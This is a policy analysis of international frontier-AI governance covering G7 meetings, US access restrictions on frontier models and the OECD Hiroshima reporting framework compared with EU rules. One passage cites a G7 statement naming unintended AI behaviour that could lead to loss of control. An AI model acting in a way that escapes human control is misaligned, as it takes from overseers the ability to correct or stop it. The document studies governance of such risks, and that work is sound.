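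The administration is less tolerant of variation inside the United States. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework, arguing that companies should not have to deal with 50 sets of rules. Supporters of interoperability make much the same complaint about differences between countries. The administration could reply that Congress has authority over the states and no international body has comparable authority over Congress. That argument concerns legitimacy and does not change companies' compliance costs abroad.

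The United States stayed involved in the joint work. The Action Plan called for American leadership in international standards bodies and for more testing of frontier models. US officials also continued to join G7 declarations, including the ministers' texts of December 2025 and May 2026 on the Hiroshima reporting framework. Da Mota and colleagues thought that no other transparency initiative had comparable support from states and companies, "especially the United States" and its leading developers. The voluntary design probably made that support possible, so other governments would risk losing US participation if they made the framework binding.

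### Access to American models and the Evian summit

National discretion gives more power to a country whose companies build frontier models than to one whose companies buy them. Anthropic released two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to the Danish news report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026), the company said four days later that it was cutting off its users' access to both models because the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners be barred from using them.

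G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day, heads of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes as a first. They discussed access to frontier models and cooperation on cyberterrorism and national security. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two already relied on each other's technology and had connected financial systems.

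The G7 leaders discussed giving other countries access through a "trusted partners" scheme, and promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also gave their finance ministers and central bank governors a role in responding to the rapid advance of frontier models, in coordination with financial supervisors. In his closing remarks, published by the G7 Research Group, Macron said the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously, so the United States had agreed to them.

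The restrictions exposed a limit of interoperability, because a Japanese or British regulator could share every definition and test with its American counterpart and still have no model to examine. The restrictions also showed that the US government will impose strict controls on AI when it makes the decision itself. For other G7 members, the case for national discretion is weaker because they had no vote on a decision that affected their companies and citizens.

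A "trusted partners" scheme could make common standards more useful. If the United States based access on, for example, how well a country protects models from theft, it would need a way to judge foreign security assessments, and accepting those assessments would come close to mutual recognition. But it could also choose partners for political reasons, and then good assessments would do little to help a country gain access.

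Washington has continued to make agreements on technology security. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The agreement suggests that the administration objects to international limits on its own developers but is willing to cooperate with allies against a shared rival.

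### The G7 chair's statement of 20 October 2026

Between the two autumn declarations, G7 digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models, with the United States taking part. France then issued a chair's statement, which is the chair's account of the meeting and commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the statement from the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation.

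The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. France, as president of the G7, also recorded its own view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". The Paris Call, which other governments signed, used the same phrase three weeks later.

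The ministers discussed measures that providers could take at every stage of development, including before release. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying, understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents. Such an approach is much weaker than convergent duties, since two governments could share everything they know about a dangerous model and still make opposite decisions about its release.

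The statement recommends using existing efforts for this work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and France did not propose a new institution. The efforts listed are the international network for AI measurement and evaluation, standards bodies such as ISO and CEN-CENELEC, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. 春夏冬 sees an advantage for Japan in this approach, since governments would fight over the design and leadership of a new body, while Japan already has a central role in the Hiroshima process.

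The most ambitious idea was a dedicated high-level group. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the problem: one on digital policy, one of national cybersecurity agencies, one of financial regulators' cyber experts, and one that reports to foreign ministers. A high-level group could connect them, which would be especially useful if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several fields at once. The ministers considered this option but did not set up the group.

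The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. It will set the agenda, chair the meetings and draft the texts, so it will have considerable influence over whether the group is created and what it does. Given its record since 2025, it is more likely to support cooperation on testing and cyber threats than a body that could restrict American developers. The other members can continue without it, as several did in Paris, but their agreement would not include the government with the most direct authority over many of the leading developers.

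### Whether shared tests have to come first

Defenders of interoperability reply that a binding regime would need shared terms and tests before it could work. A ban on releasing dangerous models means little until governments agree which models it covers, how to test them and what result counts as dangerous. Supporters of stronger rules partly accept this. The first commitment in the Paris Call is a common evaluation framework that builds on existing ones. Da Mota and colleagues would let governments write their own mandatory reporting rules as long as these were interoperable with the Hiroshima framework.

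Individual countries are doing some of this preparation together. On 13 October, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership in which their AI institutes will share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get the same result, a future treaty could rely on that test.

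Legislators can adopt binding rules before the technical standards are ready. The EU adopted binding duties in its AI Act in 2024, and European standards bodies were still writing the detailed standards in 2026. This left companies less certain about how to comply, but it gave the standards bodies a legal mandate and a reason to finish. In an international agreement, governments could likewise accept a general duty first and assign a new body to develop the tests.

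The history of the nuclear test ban supports the defenders' claim that early technical work is valuable. In 1976, an international group of scientists began studying how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear explosions, and it ran several large trials before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. This work gave negotiators a usable monitoring system but did not secure the political agreement. The treaty is still not in force because countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

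## What the Hiroshima reports show about comparability and frontier risk

By the end of November 2026, companies and other organisations had filed 60 public reports on how they apply the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, 25 using the first version of the OECD's questionnaire and 35 using the second. Regulators and customers in different countries need comparable answers to use the reports. The reports can make frontier models safer only if they lead developers to change what they do.

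### How the reporting framework works

The framework that the OECD opened after its 2024 pilot has 39 questions under seven themes: identifying risks; managing risks and securing systems; publishing information about systems; internal governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. The *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* provides an empty box with no set length after almost every question. The OECD expected the form to take three to four hours, according to *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*.

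An organisation may file a report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China was in none of these groups when the framework opened, so Chinese developers could not take part.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD also tells readers that it does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the Code. It can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else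 would first have to discover the discrepancy.

### Comparing answers from the first round

Suppose the hiring-software company wants to build its next product on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and compares their reports from April 2025. The OECD first asked how each developer defines and classifies risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) summarises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards. Anthropic (2025) refers readers to a section of its Transparency Hub. Anthropic can change that page at any time, so a later reader may not find the answer it gave in 2025.

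In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links. They read all 24, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. The shortest report, from a small German consultancy, was 9 pages, and the longest, from Microsoft, was 60. Anthropic's was 10 pages and OpenAI's was 30.

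The organisations also differed in what they covered. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined those with details of particular models or systems, and only one focused more on specific models. Eight answered mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the rest mixed perspectives. A buyer choosing between two models would therefore often be comparing one company's general policy with another's account of a product.

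Even the more detailed answers were hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. Many described red-teaming, but few gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many of the questions covered only whether an organisation did something, not how.

Organisations also had different readers in mind. For their University of Tokyo working paper *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 participants, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones. Ema and colleagues identified audiences including the G7 and the OECD, regulators, and business customers. A company that wants to influence regulators has little reason to give the details a customer needs for a contract.

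Ema and colleagues proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises its analysis of the first 20 submissions, participants thought rankings could penalise honesty and discourage participation. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But companies also have an interest in avoiding comparisons that would expose their weaknesses.

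The OECD found that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, and that few organisations had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. It acknowledged that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the form's lack of structure.

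All three studies have limits. The OECD classified what organisations wrote about themselves, so its findings cannot show that they follow the practices they describe. The Tokyo interviews cover a small group of volunteers, mostly from one country. The Brookings survey reached people outside the framework, but researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, and about half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The survey therefore cannot show how regulators or corporate buyers in general would use the reports.

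### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. Organisations from seven countries had tried it out first, according to the OECD (2026). It has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Organisations state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the form shows which questions suit each role.

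Many questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description. In 2025 the OECD asked organisations to describe how they tested their systems. It now offers a list that includes internal red-teaming, independent third-party red-teaming and public benchmarks, and asks whether a national AI safety institute takes part. Readers can count how many organisations claim each practice, but they cannot tell how thorough it is. Two developers could both tick independent red-teaming even if one gave outside experts an afternoon and the other three months.

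The OECD published the first 31 reports on 2 October. Organisations had submitted them between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Nine came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had supplied none in the first round. Seven came from Japan and six from the United States. The participants included OpenAI, a South Korean school and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

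The clearest improvement is in what readers can learn about AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. The first version had no question about them. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these:

- 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 described how they deal with agents in risk management across a system's life.
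- Eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach, as well as the model.

The other six organisations may address the risks of agents without reporting it. Each organisation also counts once in these figures, so a company with a handful of internal research agents has the same weight as one with agent features in thousands of product releases.

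Microsoft helped draft version 2.0 but still considers inconsistent measurement a major gap in the industry, according to IT Brief Australia. The new form has a field for "metrics used", where organisations can name their measures without giving the results. Version 2.0 therefore makes it easier to compare which practices organisations claim to follow, but provides much less information about how well those practices work.

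Researchers could test comparability directly by giving several regulators and corporate buyers the same reports and asking them to compare the companies on one practice, such as outside testing. If the readers agreed, and the companies' records supported their conclusions, the reports would be comparable in a useful sense.

### What the overlap with EU rules means

In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. Providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

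In *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog article that does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". This means that about 46% of all questions align strongly or partly (0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464). About 34% deal with matters that the EU regime covers but fall short of partial alignment, and the remaining 20% fall outside the regime.

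CeSIA probably counted more than the 31 numbered questions, since 25 of 31 would round to 81% and 24 to 77%. It may have counted parts of questions separately. The combined figure includes partial matches, so the share of answers a company could reuse unchanged is probably below 46%.

The figures measure how much of the Hiroshima questionnaire the EU regime covers, and the questionnaire could cover a much smaller share of the EU regime. Ségerie and Salter therefore recommend that companies reuse evidence from their EU compliance work in their Hiroshima reports. This saves companies some work, but it may not save much if the form still takes only a few hours. Companies would save more if they could use a Hiroshima report to meet EU duties, but the mapping does not show that they can.

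A comparison of the measures each text sets out for developers is more informative than the percentages. It should include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU column describes the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models.

| | Hiroshima framework, version 2.0 | EU Code of Practice | Seoul commitments |
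|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe the thresholds for severe risk, or the policies used instead | Define levels of risk in advance, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them |
| Outside evaluation | State whether independent parties carry out red-teaming | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Consider outside evaluations where appropriate |
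| Incidents | Describe how reports are received and shared | Report serious incidents to authorities, with first deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Share information, with no deadline |
| Enforcement | The OECD can remove an organisation from its list | The European Commission can enforce the underlying duties and impose fines | No enforcement body |

All three texts deal with thresholds, and in version 2.0 the OECD cites the Seoul commitments as an example. But a developer without thresholds could answer the Hiroshima question fully by describing its policies. The same developer would break the Seoul commitments if it had signed them, and would fail to follow the EU Code.

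The texts differ in a similar way on outside evaluation. The OECD lets organisations judge whether a red team is "independent". The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on it.

Enforcement is the largest difference. A developer can decline to sign the EU Code, but it must still comply with the AI Act if it sells in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But interface, a European think tank, has argued that the Code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

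The overlap in subjects therefore does not make the duties equivalent. To show how much legal value the overlap has, the Commission could examine the evidence behind a few Hiroshima reports and state which AI Act duties, if any, that evidence would satisfy.

### Which frontier developers filed

Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had filed under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026. Google probably had too, since the text of the OECD's register omits the name from one American filing, as it does from Google's 2025 report. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged in May to file but had not yet done so, although Amazon completed the first version in October 2025. Meta and xAI did not file in either round. About 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged to file had done so.

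Some of the developers that did not file Hiroshima reports had accepted other commitments. Amazon and Mistral signed the EU Code of Practice, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. All four had made the Seoul commitments, so a developer without a Hiroshima report may still have a safety policy. But without these reports, readers cannot compare all the leading developers in one place, and the OECD cannot compel developers to file.

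### Test results and stopping conditions

To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an outsider needs to know how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities and what result would make the developer stop. The Brookings study found few such measurements in the first round. In version 2.0, the OECD asks whether a developer's public documentation includes summaries of safety evaluations and red-teaming, and requests links, but it does not ask for the results themselves.

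The OECD asks developers about thresholds for severe risk, and about who decides whether to release a model and what evidence they need. These are its closest questions to stopping conditions, but it does not explicitly ask what would make a developer halt training. It also has no separate question about models that developers use internally before release, where the case for common international rules is strongest. Developers may volunteer this information, but the OECD tells them to leave out anything confidential or sensitive. This is reasonable for a public website, since details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker, but it excludes some of the most important evidence.

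The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of leading developers, addresses stopping conditions more directly. It urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. It also recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. Both companies filed Hiroshima reports in 2026. The OECD accepts any complete report, even if the developer's stopping rule is vague or can be overridden.

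### Whether reporting changes conduct

Several participants in the first round told the OECD that writing their reports had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That could help in an emergency, when engineers need to know who can withdraw a model. Bogen and colleagues, who published their survey questions, also asked participants whether filing had encouraged changes to their internal policies. A positive answer would be a company's own account, and the company could change its policies without changing its decisions about models.

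None of the three studies compared developers' conduct before and after filing, or with that of similar developers that did not file. They do not show that a developer delayed a release, ran an extra test or added a safeguard because of its report. Reporting may still affect conduct, since the framework is less than two years old and any influence through customers or competitors may take longer to appear.

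Comparing developers that file reports with those that do not would be difficult, because few companies build frontier models and the more careful ones may be more willing to report. Dated internal records would be better evidence. A government AI institute with access to them could find out whether a safeguard described in a 2026 report existed before the company began writing the report, why the company adopted the safeguard, and whether staff followed it when they released the next model.
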